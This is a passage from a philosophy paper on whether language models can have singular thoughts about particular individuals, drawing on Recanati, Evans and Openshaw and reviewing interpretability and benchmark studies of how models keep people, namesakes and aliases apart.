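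The relation, not the file's contents, determines what the file is about. A Mont Blanc file containing "4,000 metres high" and "the tallest mountain in Europe" would still be about Mont Blanc even if both entries were wrong.

Recanati's best argument starts from a walker who looks at a mountain and judges that it is less than 4,000 metres high. She also believes that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high, but doesn't realise that she is looking at it. Her beliefs conflict, but she isn't being irrational. If we say only that both beliefs are about the same mountain, she seems to contradict herself. If we say she thinks about it only through descriptions, her thoughts are no longer directly about the mountain. Recanati can say that she has two files on one mountain and hasn't connected them.

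Recanati keeps a requirement of acquaintance, a relation through which a thinker can gain information about a thing, but treats it as a claim about what mental files are for. Le Verrier opened a file on Neptune before anyone had observed the planet, because he expected to learn more about it. Astronomers then found it, so the file served its purpose, and Recanati thinks Le Verrier had been having singular thoughts about Neptune all along. Le Verrier also opened a file on "Vulcan", a planet he thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit. There was no such planet, so in that case he had only the vehicle for a singular thought, without any thought content.

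A model would meet Recanati's requirements if it kept its information about Peano together, if the function of the store holding that information was to collect it from one individual, and if the model was suitably connected to Peano. Recanati counts communication as a way of being related to a thing, so a model trained only on text could have the right connection. Researchers can investigate whether models organise information this way.

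However, a file-like store would not be enough. Recanati observes that people also use files for things that don't exist. A listener who hears "Mary had a baby and named her Sue" starts a file for the baby, but has to discard it if the sentence began with "I don't believe that". Recanati calls this a derived function because he thinks files first served to track real things. We can't assume the same about a language model, which learns to follow characters in novels and real mathematicians at the same time. The function of its stores might be to track whatever a text treats as one individual, real or not.

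### Doing without acquaintance

John Hawthorne and David Manley deny that singular thought requires any special contact with its object. In a passage that Recanati quotes, they call acquaintance "an unwanted relic of a bygone era".

One of their arguments concerns belief reports. They hold that if a report of the form "John believes that Ann is tall" is true, John must have a singular thought about Ann. People often make such reports truly when the believer has had no contact with the person, so they conclude that singular thought doesn't require contact. Recanati replies with an extreme case, in which John believes that every six-year-old can learn tennis in ten lessons. Ann is six, and John has never heard of her. Someone could truly tell her, "John believes that you can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." By their argument, John would then have a singular thought about Ann, and Recanati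 reports that Hawthorne accepted this conclusion at a seminar in 2008. But John's belief is completely general, so counting it as singular would eliminate the distinction between singular and general thought. Openshaw rejects the argument for much the same reason.

Hawthorne and Manley's better argument is that nobody can say where acquaintance ends. It seems that we can think about Homer because we have his poems, and that detectives could think about Jack the Ripper because they had his victims' bodies. Hawthorne and Manley ask why Le Verrier could not also have thought about Neptune through its effects on the orbit of Uranus. Recanati accepts that there is no sharp line, but says his view predicts this, because whenever it is unclear whether someone is acquainted with a thing, it is also unclear whether their thought is singular. The reply is fair, since a distinction can be real without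 being sharp, but it leaves Recanati unable to settle the cases that matter most for language models, whose connection to Peano is long and indirect.

Robin Jeshion takes a position between these two. She agrees that singular thought doesn't require acquaintance, but denies that people can have a singular thought about anything they can describe. On her view, a thinker opens a file only on something that is significant to them, for instance because of their plans or feelings. Her best evidence is the Unabomber case, in which the investigators knew of the bomber only by description but seem to have had a particular man in mind. Recanati answers that the evidence the bomber left connected the investigators to him, and that we open files on things that matter to us because we expect to learn more about them.

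Bell (2023), in *Singular Thought*, argues that philosophers use the term "singular thought" for several distinct notions, so some of this dispute may be verbal. But the views set different requirements for a model. Hawthorne and Manley require no link to Peano beyond what it takes to have a thought about him at all. They still require a thinker, because their test relies on true reports of what somebody believes, and critics dispute reports such as "the chatbot believes that Peano was Italian". Jeshion's condition could be harder for a model to meet than Recanati's. A chatbot that has to find out where Peano was born has a task that concerns him, but it is doubtful whether he matters to it in the way the Unabomber mattered to the investigators.

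### Accuracy without belief

Dickie and Openshaw both state their conditions in terms of beliefs, and Dickie also requires justification. Many philosophers deny that language models have beliefs or justification in the ordinary sense. Still, a model might be reliably accurate about Peano, and one of Openshaw's examples suggests that reliable accuracy could matter more than justification.

Researchers tell a volunteer called Halle that everything she sees when she wakes up will be a hallucination, but they have actually filled the room with butterflies and put a small elephant in the corner. Halle believes her eyes anyway. This is irrational given what they told her, but she is surely thinking about the elephant. Openshaw points out that Dickie's official condition can't explain this, because it relies on beliefs that it would be rational to form. He suggests revising the condition so that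 it applies to the channel that produces the beliefs, not the person who has them. Halle's eyesight is a good source of information about the elephant, even though she has reason not to trust it.

The revised condition is easier to apply to a machine, because a channel can be good whether a person or a machine receives the information. A model has no basic need to think about things, but that may not matter, since Pepp doubts that Dickie's argument really depends on such a need. But Openshaw concedes that the revised account adds little to the claim that thinking about a thing requires a good channel of information from it, which is close to the causal view that Dickie hoped to improve on. He suspects that perception, memory and testimony may each support thought in a different way.

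If we replace beliefs with stored states that lead a model to give certain answers, reliable accuracy could help explain why those states are about Peano and not about their other causes. The answers tend to be right about Peano, but would be right about his printers or Gödel only by chance.

It is less clear that accuracy could show that the states are about Peano rather than his name. If the relevant state stands for teaching in Turin, the answer "taught in Turin" seems to fit only the man, because a string of letters can't teach. But the state might stand only for the tendency of certain words to occur near each other, and then the model's states could be just as accurate about the string "Peano". Dickie and Openshaw set aside how thoughts come to be about properties. That is reasonable for people, who can obviously think about teaching, but whether a model's states can be about teaching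 is part of what is in dispute. A theory of function or use would have to settle that first.

A printed encyclopedia is also reliably accurate about Peano, and not by accident, with separate entries for the facts about him and the facts about Gödel. Nobody concludes that the encyclopedia is thinking about Peano. Reliable accuracy may determine which thing a thought is about, but it can't turn a stored record into a thought. Openshaw's condition doesn't imply that the encyclopedia is thinking about him either, because it applies only to structures that store beliefs.

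## Evidence on whether models keep individual things apart

Encyclopedia editors put the facts about Peano and the facts about Gödel under separate headings. Nobody arranges a language model's weights this way, and training on text might have produced a system that stores information only by name. Two kinds of test can help show whether it did. A model that organised information only by name would treat two people called Peano as one person, and one person with two names as two people. A model that organised it by individual would avoid both mistakes, at least when the text gave enough clues.

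### Features that mark a name as familiar

A more basic question than whether a model can tell Peano from Gödel is whether it can tell names it has information about from names it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, investigated this in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and prompted the model to complete statements about each. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

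They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a few active features from a very large stock. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that responded to familiarity in general, and not just to familiar films, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories. The best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature, which they found by reversing the subtraction, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

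Altering these features changed whether the model answered questions. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown items. When they turned up the unknown feature, the model refused nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they turned up the known feature. Part of the explanation is that some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and these heads attend to the name less when the unknown feature is active. The interventions were about twice the size of the model's usual activations at that point, and they had weaker effects in the bigger model.

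Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse questions by default. Features that lead to a refusal are active whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress the refusal. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model says it can't find a record of him. When researchers turned up the features for known answers, it instead named a sport, apparently at random. But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

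These experiments show that the features affect the model's answers, which is one of the conditions Coelho Mollo and Millière place on representation. But the features seem to carry information about the model's own store of facts, not about any particular person. The same feature is active for Michael Jordan and LeBron James, so it can't distinguish them. It may also be a response to familiar strings. One extra letter, in "Michael Joordan", was enough to activate the unknown feature, whereas a human reader would see a misspelling and still think of Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by the facts the model could supply, not by how often the names occur, but a model can usually supply facts about names that occur often.

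Models are sometimes familiar with a name but have little information about its bearer. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that wasn't already in the question. An accurate biography of a namesake counted as a failure. On average, 87 per cent of the models' answers about open-source software projects earned credit, compared with 9 per cent for people listed as authors of GPT-5's system card, the document describing the model's safety tests. Models evidently learn little about a person from the appearance of their name in a long list in a well-known document.

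In Li and Shi's test, scores for invented people were close to zero. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific individual for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names. The two results are compatible because a model can claim to recognise a name without producing any correct facts about anyone. Together, they suggest that a model's own report is poor evidence of what it has stored.

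A familiar name can also lead a model to credit someone with another person's work. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Some features for known names were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to prevent a refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

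### Features for particular people and places

Other features are more selective. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features related to Michael Jordan activates the general features for known names. Anthropic had earlier extracted millions of features from a middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet, including features for San Francisco and for the chemist Rosalind Franklin. These responded to images of the person or place as well as to names or descriptions in many languages.

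This is hard to explain if the features track only strings, because a city's names in different scripts may share no characters, and a photograph of the city need not contain any writing. The finding fits the idea of a referential profile, and Rhee takes such features as indirect evidence for it.

A feature for a thing can be active even when the prompt doesn't name it. In one experiment, researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia were active, although the prompt did not contain the word, and the model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile system disorders. Preeclampsia is a condition, not an individual, but researchers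 could do the same experiment with a description of Peano's career that left out his name.

Such a result would rule out the simplest version of the string explanation, but a feature might still stand for a topic. A feature that responds to Rosalind Franklin's name, portrait and description might be about her, or it might be about the things people mention along with her, such as X-ray photographs of DNA. A good test would be a passage about her colleague Maurice Wilkins that discusses the same photographs and laboratory. If the feature were just as active there, it probably wouldn't stand for Franklin.

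### Two individuals with one name

Namesakes allow a more direct test, because the string stays the same while the individual changes. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used about 160,000 sentences from a dataset that records which person, place or organisation each name stands for. They gave each sentence twice to five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, and recorded the activation at the end of each name's second occurrence. These models can't use words that come later in the text, so the repetition put the whole sentence before the recorded name.

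A further test measured whether activations for the same individual lie close together and apart from those for other individuals. The score combines two proportions, which are the share of activations near the centre of, say, the Obama group that are for Obama, and the share of all Obama activations that lie there. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation. On names that several things share, the models' overall scores were between 0.8 and 0.9, far above those of simpler methods that give a word the same vector wherever it occurs.

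The separation develops as the model processes the text. In Llama-2 7B, the activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed at the input but clearly separate by the eighth layer. Over the same layers, the score for shared names rises from 0.38 to 0.87. This is direct evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's worry about "bat", since the activations for a shared name are alike only at the input.

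However, the activations might separate by subject matter. Sentences about the country tend to mention Tbilisi and those about the state Atlanta, and attention mixes information from these words into the activation for "Georgia". Sakata and colleagues also reduced each activation to 20 numbers using a method that favours whatever best separates the labelled groups. Millière and Buckner warn that finding information in activations does not show that a model uses it.

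In one experiment, Sakata and colleagues tested whether a model can use an activation to identify an individual. They took the activation for a place such as San Diego from one text and inserted it into a question asking whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the activation carries something the model can use to identify the place. But the model was only slightly more likely to answer correctly for individuals whose activations separated more cleanly, with a correlation of 0.18. The method also can't detect that a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama unless both are in the data.

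Researchers can also ask models directly whether two names refer to the same person. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) put this question to five models, using pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world. The models could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. In five of the pairs, two different people had exactly the same name, such as Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the models got none of these right in 25 attempts. When also given short descriptions from historical sources, they got 24 right and declined to decide in the remaining case.

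The score of zero can overstate a model's failure, because Chen and Zhang count declining to answer as wrong, and declining is sensible when the model has only the same name twice. Across the whole test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined about 96 per cent of the name-only questions and got the rest right. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never declined, so it must have taken each of the five pairs for a single person. It also correctly distinguished ten pairs when it had only the descriptions, but judged each pair to be one person once Chen and Zhang put the names back. This is good evidence that a matching name can override facts that distinguish two people, at least in Qwen3-8B.

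The larger models' success on questions that came with descriptions is weaker evidence that they store information by individual, because the descriptions supplied what they needed. A program that measured only how similar the two descriptions were got 86 per cent of these questions right. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) describes a similar task, in which models decide whether two database records concern the same person or organisation. GPT-5 Nano scored 94.95 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed matches and false ones. It was prompted to look for contradictions, such as different dates, and to accept a match if it found none. Evans's man on the mountainside could reject the look-alike sheep in much the same way, but the researchers gave GPT-5 Nano the method.

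### When namesakes merge

Older models often merged people who shared a name when writing about them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave a model five passages that could be about several of these people and asked for a biography. Human readers then judged how many people each biography seemed to describe and how many people its facts were about. Llama-13b-chat's biographies seemed to describe 1.0 person on average but combined facts about 1.7. ChatGPT's seemed to describe 2.2 and combined facts about 2.3, so it mostly kept people with the same name apart.

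One of the merged biographies was of John Hemming, the historian and explorer who wrote about the Incas and the peoples of the Amazon. The model credited him with another John Hemming's physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford. In another case, Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936, had died in 1970, the year a different Dick Hanley, in American football, died. Every claim in the Hanley biography was true of one of the two men, so checking each claim separately gave the biography a perfect score.

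The passages that Chiang and Lee supplied sometimes had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model could have told the men apart but didn't. We would expect this from a system that collects whatever appears near a name. But the model was copying from passages, so its failure doesn't show that its stored information about the two men was also mixed up. Both models date from 2023, and ChatGPT did better, so even then not all language models failed in this way.

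Newer models still treat namesakes unevenly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models 1,000 sets of passages about different things with the same name, and asked for summaries that covered each of them. They estimated how much each passage influenced the summary, on a scale where 0 means all the passages had equal influence and 100 means only one had any. GPT-5 scored 26.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 24.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20.5. In the summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, the first passage had 69 per cent of the influence. An uneven summary could describe one namesake accurately and neglect another without merging them, so these scores don't measure how often current models confuse namesakes.

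Some apparent merging comes from the way people file a model's answers, not from the model itself. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) discusses databases built by collecting these answers and filing them under names. This filing merges a major European city and a film with the actor Mathieu Amalric into a single entry, "Munich", even though the model had correctly listed Munich as a city in one answer and as Amalric's work in another.

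*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by using descriptions to decide which entries to combine. Human evaluators agreed with some decisions, such as keeping two entries called "Brother Jack" separate. They rejected a decision to combine GSettings, an interface Linux programs use for their settings, with dconf, the software that usually stores those settings. A system that only matched names would not have made this mistake, because the two names are nothing alike. The system combined the entries because the two things are closely related, so a system that uses more than names can still fail to keep individual things apart.

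### One individual under several names

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether activations for different names of the same thing lie together. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, again well above the simpler methods. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for shared names, because the researchers grouped the data differently. Scores fell when the names looked very different. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés.

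Different names for the same organisation also led to different answers. Llama-2 7B completed sentences about when organisations were founded and where their headquarters were, using several names for each organisation. On average, 71 per cent of the completions for an organisation agreed when its names were similar, compared with 39 per cent when they were very different. Each group had just 20 organisations. Separate storage could explain the difference, but a less common name may also give the model less information to use.

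Even if the model stores information separately under each name, it might still have states about the organisations. People can have two mental files on one thing without realising it, as Recanati's walker did. Failing an alias test may only show that nothing in the model links the two sets of information. Passing one is more informative, because it requires a connection that the names' spelling doesn't supply.

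Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, looked for such connections in 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each consisting of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They asked five models whether the two names stood for the same person, and mixed in pairs of different people who mostly had the same occupation. They wrote the names sometimes in the Latin alphabet and sometimes in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. With the questions in English, the percentages of correct answers were:

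| Model | Same person, Latin | Different people, Latin | Same person, Devanagari | Different people, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3 | 99.6 | 28.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 98.1 | 41.5 | 97.3 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 93.7 | 47.9 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 68.1 | 99.3 | 27.7 | 99.9 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 87.6 | 97.2 | 82.7 | 97.2 |

Gemma's high scores for matching names mean little, because it also judged most pairs of different people to be the same person. Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted for Indian languages, did well on both kinds of pair in both scripts. Changing the script of the names, while keeping the people and the question the same, halved the number of matches Qwen accepted. With questions in Marathi, the share it accepted fell from 35.1 to 8.5 per cent.

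Qwen's activations nevertheless contained information that its answers did not reflect. Gopal and colleagues trained a probe, like those Goldstein and Levinstein describe for Othello, on pairs in the Latin alphabet, then applied it to Devanagari pairs with questions in Marathi. The probe's accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, was 92.5 per cent. Qwen's own answers were right 52.5 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Much of the gap arose because Qwen answered "yes" too rarely, since adding a constant to its score for that answer raised its accuracy to 87.9 per cent.

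The probe's first result does not by itself show that Qwen links names that belong to one person, because a crude program that compared only features such as shared letters and length did just as well, with 93.3 per cent. Many aliases resemble the original name, so spelling is often enough to match them. Gopal and colleagues therefore chose new non-matching pairs whose names were more alike. The spelling program fell to 79.6 per cent, while the probe still reached 90.8. This is some of the best evidence that a model's states connect names by something beyond spelling, although the researchers acknowledge that subtler spelling cues or the familiarity of the names could explain part of the probe's advantage.

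Adding a single vector to Qwen's activations at the second name also raised the share of matching pairs it accepted in Marathi from 6.5 to 33.5 per cent, while it still rejected 98.5 per cent of the non-matching pairs. None of the people in these pairs had been used to construct the vector. Since the vector was the same for everyone, it can't have supplied facts about any of them. It mostly made the model readier to accept a match, which suggests that at least some of the information needed to tell the pairs apart was already there.

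An earlier finding seemed to show that models fail to connect two ways of referring to the same person. In 2023, researchers trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and found that the models could not name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They called this the reversal curse, because learning "A is B" did not teach a model "B is A". The same problem affected facts about real people. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually could not name her son.

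Later work suggests that the reversal curse is more a limit on how models store and retrieve facts learned in training than a general inability to see that "is" works in both directions. Models can usually draw the reversed conclusion when the original sentence is in the prompt, and training on text in both orders reduces the problem. Next-token prediction trains a model to go from a name to the words that follow it, which may do little to help it get from those words back to the name. People have a milder version of this problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

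The reversal curse is still evidence against the idea that a model that learns a fact from one sentence can automatically recall it starting from either thing the sentence mentions. Li and Shi report a related imbalance in more recent models, which recognise software by independent creators more often than they recognise the creators. This could simply be because people write more about the software.

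### Attaching facts to the right person in a passage

A model must sometimes keep apart people it has no stored information about. Suppose a passage says that Anna lives in Turin and Bruno lives in Jena, and a user asks who lives in Jena. To answer, the model has to connect each city with the right person, not just register that all four names occur in the passage. Researchers call this binding.

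Researchers study binding by running a model on two slightly different passages, copying activations from one run into the other, and checking how the answer changes. With short lists, models seem to rely mainly on order. If a list pairs Anna with Turin and then Bruno with Jena, a model asked about Jena retrieves the person in the second pair. Experiments in 2025 found that this signal becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. Models then also use the word "Jena" to retrieve the person connected with it, and a more direct pointer to the name they need to produce.

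Binding is the best evidence that models can set up something like a temporary mental file, since the model connects a new person with new facts as it reads. But binding works just as well if Anna and Bruno are characters in a story, so it shows that a model can keep track of who is who in a text without showing that its states are about anyone outside the text. A signal that marks the first pair in a list could be tracking positions in the passage rather than people.

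Stored associations can also interfere with what a question specifies. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose between two scientists, only one of whom met the decisive condition in the question. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a preference for famous names would produce. One GPT setting was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. The paper attributes the mistakes to links between a scientist and a particular institution, award, role or field, which can outweigh the condition.

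An error of this kind could look exactly like Luke's, which came from reading a false article. A model might answer that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic because it strongly associates "Peano" with arithmetic, even if it had stored correct and separate information about Peano and Gödel. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the model about each man separately and check which of its states led to the wrong answer.

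## Whether a model's output can be an information-based thought

A model that keeps its facts about Peano separate from its facts about Gödel has an organised store of information, and Evans's account of thought starts from stores of this kind. He wrote that people are "gatherers, transmitters and storers of information". Openshaw explains that Evans called perception, communication and memory together the informational system, and thought that our ability to think about particular things depends on it. Language models also store and transmit information in some sense, so we can ask how far they fit the rest of the account.

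### From information to a thought

For Evans, a piece of information is a content, such as that something is red and round, and it can be false. He did not mean the kind of information that smoke carries about fire.

Evans's example is a photograph of a red ball on a yellow cube. He wrote its content as Red(x) & Ball(x) & Yellow(y) & Square(y) & On Top Of(x, y), where x and y are blanks that any such pair of objects could fill. The photograph is still *of* one particular ball, because that ball was in front of the camera. Grush compares this to a witness who sees Fat Tony hand some loot to Two-Gun Rathbone but writes only "X handed the loot to Y". The report fits many other exchanges, but to judge how well the witness did, we would have to compare it with the one the witness saw. Information can be of an object in this way without being a thought about it. The photograph model is therefore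 right about information, and Evans objected to philosophers extending it to thought.

Openshaw illustrates the further steps with Alice, who is looking at Leonard the cat. Her eyesight is an information link because it is delivering information from a single cat. The link feeds a body of information, perhaps that he is small, ginger and sitting by an empty bowl. She treats everything that arrives this way as coming from one thing, so she doesn't have to work out that each new glimpse is of the same cat. The body of information governs what she thinks, so if she sees Leonard turn away from a full bowl, she will stop judging that he is hungry. She also has a way of identifying him, since she can tell where he is. Her thought is well-grounded if the cat she identifies is the cat her information came from.

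Evans allowed links through testimony and memory as well as perception. For example, a friend could describe Leonard to Alice over the phone. This matters for language models because nearly all of a text-only model's information about Peano is testimony.

### How such thoughts fail

An information-based thought can fail because it has no object. If Alice hallucinates a cat, her information doesn't come from a cat and she doesn't identify one. A similar case arose when researchers altered a model's activations and it made up an answer about a basketball player called Wilson Brown. Evans held that someone in Alice's position doesn't have the kind of thought she takes herself to have. Sainsbury points out that we don't ordinarily talk this way. Suppose a couple hoping for a daughter decide to call her Jane and spend weeks discussing how to paint Jane's room, but never conceive a child. We would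 say that they had been thinking about Jane. Sainsbury accepts that Evans meant "thinking about" in a different sense, but doubts that that sense fits the concept we use.

Information can also come from more than one object. Suppose several small ginger cats are wandering around the garden, and Alice, who isn't paying much attention, takes them for one cat. Her information comes from all of them. Evans wrote that someone in this position "may essay a thought and literally think nothing at all".

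In a third kind of failure, the information comes from one object and the thinker identifies another. Luke may be an example. His only information is that Peano proved incompleteness in 1931. Gödel proved it, and presumably the article's writer attached the wrong name to his achievement. If so, Luke got the name from Peano and the information from Gödel. If he identifies his man as the person the article calls Peano, he identifies someone other than the source of his information, and the thought isn't well-grounded. If he identifies him as whoever proved incompleteness, he identifies the source, but then he is thinking about Gödel while his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Either way, Luke's case supports the claim that his word refers to Peano much better than the claim that he has a thought about Peano.

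### The conditions for thinking "that cat"

Evans gave his most detailed conditions for demonstrative thoughts, which people express with words such as "that" while perceiving something. On Openshaw's reading there are four:

1. Information from the link fills the thinker's body of information about the thing.
2. The thinker is still in contact with the thing, and is disposed to revise that body of information directly when more arrives.
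3. The link enables the thinker to locate the thing relative to themselves, and so in the wider world.
4. The thinker knows how to find out what kind of thing it is.

The thinker can get a lot wrong and still meet these conditions. An angler who feels a tug on the line can't say exactly where the fish is, but can find it by following the line. Someone wearing prisms that shift everything to one side can find an object by moving around while watching it. A viewer watching a footballer on television can't find the footballer this way, because nothing in the picture leads to where the footballer is. Evans thought the viewer could think about the player only with the help of a description, such as "the person this picture comes from".

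If we replace "thinker" with "system", we can apply the conditions to three set-ups:

| Condition | Recall from trained weights | Passage in the prompt | Robot following an object by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information fills the body of information | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Contact continues and new information revises it | No | Yes, during the conversation | Yes |
| The system can locate the object | No | No | Yes, if the camera is on its own body |
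| The system can find out the object's kind | Yes, from stored facts | Yes, from the text | Yes, by inspecting it |

### Recalling Peano from the weights

Suppose a user asks where Peano was born and the model answers without searching. The information stored in the model came from Peano through a long chain of testimony. It is less clear that the model has a single body of information about him, because a model that can retrieve a fact from a person's name often can't retrieve the name from the fact.

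The model fails the second condition because its weights stay fixed while it runs. Developers can train it further, but no channel from Peano stays open between training runs. It fails the third because Peano is dead and it can't locate him. A historian can't either, so nobody alive can have a demonstrative thought about Peano, and these failures don't set the model apart from us.

A fairer comparison is with thoughts that use a description such as "the Russian I met yesterday". Evans counted these as information-based too, but they must be well-grounded, so it matters which description the thinker uses. "The man who published axioms for arithmetic in 1889" fits Peano, the source of the information, but "the man who first discovered those axioms" fits Dedekind, if what Kripke had heard is right. A thought that relied on the second description would then fail because it identified the wrong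 man.

A chatbot's ability to output either description doesn't show that its stored information depends on one of them. A simple test would be to tell the model that Dedekind discovered the axioms. Someone who thought of Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms should conclude from this that Peano and Dedekind were the same man. If the model's later answers credit Dedekind with the discovery but still give the two men different birthplaces, its information about Peano probably didn't depend on that description.

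### A passage about Peano in the prompt

Suppose a user pastes in a page about Peano's years in Turin. The page affects the model's answers, and if the user corrects a date on it, the model can use the new date from then on. So the model meets the first two conditions while the conversation lasts, although the corrections change its activations, not its weights.

Sainsbury describes a theory in linguistics, discourse representation theory, that fits this set-up. A says, "I've invited a lady friend to dinner," and B asks, "Is she a lawyer?" B knows almost nothing about the friend, but "she" refers to whoever A had in mind. According to the theory, B has created a discourse referent, a mental stand-in for the friend to which B can attach whatever A says next. The theory allows that such a stand-in can sometimes let B think directly about her. The experiments in which models connect people with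 cities as they read a passage suggest that models create something similar.

Sainsbury observes that a discourse referent is about as far as one can get from what Evans required for thought. B couldn't pick the friend out of a crowd, and if A made her up, B's discourse referent stands for nobody. But B has information from a particular person, and can identify her as the friend A mentioned. On Evans's account, this could support a descriptive thought that is also information-based. Even *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes a small allowance for this sort of context, since its argument about "quite tall" sets aside outputs that piggy-back on a user's prompt.

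A prompt can also produce the two-object failure, as it did when Llama-13b-chat wrote a biography of the swimmer Dick Hanley that gave the year of death of another man with the same name. The biography combined information from two men, much as Alice's idea of a single cat combined information from several.

Whether such a biography is about nobody should depend on how thoroughly the model mixed up information about the two men. Evans accepted that a body of information can contain mistakes. Openshaw reads him as requiring, for things we remember, only that the object be the dominant source of the information. One wrong date in a biography that otherwise came from the swimmer looks like a mistake about the swimmer. If half the biography came from each man, neither would be the dominant source, and on Evans's account there would be no thought about either. The name could still refer on Evans's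 earlier theory of dominant sources, because other people would still keep their information about the two Hanleys separate.

Information stored in the model can also enter its reply. Suppose a user describes her aardvark, Peano, and the model replies that Peano eats termites and published axioms for arithmetic. The reply combines information from the aardvark with information from the mathematician Peano. This would be harmless as a deliberate joke, but if the model has confused the two, it is another case in which the information comes from two objects.

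### Following an object through a camera

The third set-up needs a system that stays in contact with an object, such as a robot that runs on a model like Google's Gemini Robotics. Suppose someone tells the robot to keep track of a particular mug while people move it around a kitchen. Its camera supplies information about the mug's colour and position, and each new image revises that information. The robot can drive up to the mug, and it can turn it over to find out whether it is really a vase. In the best case, the robot meets all four conditions, much as Alice does with Leonard. If its lens distorts the picture, it can correct for the distortion by moving, like the person wearing prisms.

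These conditions concern what the system can do now, so unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, they don't require the robot's successes to have shaped the language model's weights. But in a robot with separate parts for language, vision and movement, the whole robot may meet the conditions while the language model inside it does not.

Much depends on where the camera is. Grush notes that ordinary perceptual abilities don't reveal the location of whatever a distant video camera is pointing at. A model that receives pictures from a fixed camera in an unknown building is like the television viewer, and could identify the mug only as the thing in the picture. If it can look up the camera's location and direction, it may be able to work out where the mug is, but it can't do so from the pictures alone.

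An agent can also follow an object through repeated queries, for example by checking a courier's website every ten minutes for a parcel's position. Unlike Alice, the agent gets a position on the map without any sense of where the parcel is relative to itself, and it may have no body for the parcel to be near. So it doesn't meet the third condition as Evans stated it. But Evans thought that the most basic way to identify a material object was by its kind and its place at a time, and "the parcel in the Turin depot at noon" comes close to that. The agent may be better able to distinguish the parcel from other objects than to have a thought it could express with "that parcel". The agent also depends on the tracking number. If a clerk swaps two labels, the agent will receive information from one parcel while the number on the order identifies another.

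If the mug disappears behind a kettle and somebody slides an identical mug out from the other side, the robot in the kitchen will probably keep adding to the same record, which will then contain information from two mugs. Evans used the term "re-identification" for the way people gather information from separate encounters and treat it as coming from one thing. A robot that receives a still picture every few seconds has to do this constantly. But Alice could make the same mistake, so the possibility of error doesn't show that the robot had no thought about the first mug before the switch.

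### Meaning to think of the source

A security camera that turns to follow a cat also comes close to meeting several of the conditions. It receives information from the cat, updates that information, and keeps pointing at the cat. Hardly anyone would say that it is thinking about the cat. Evans wrote his conditions for thinkers who already have concepts and can combine them, as the Generality Constraint requires. He also assumed that a thinker has an "overriding intention" that the thing they identify should be the thing their information came from. Because Alice has this intention, a mismatch counts as a failure for her.

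Grush gives the example of a vague memory of someone in a clown suit at a childhood party. If you wonder whether that person had a successful career as a clown, you aim to think about whoever was in the suit. Grush adds that this aim doesn't have to be explicit, as long as the thinker is sensitive to where the information came from. Infants, for instance, are sensitive to whether objects can pass through barriers, though nobody supposes they have worked out a theory of objects.

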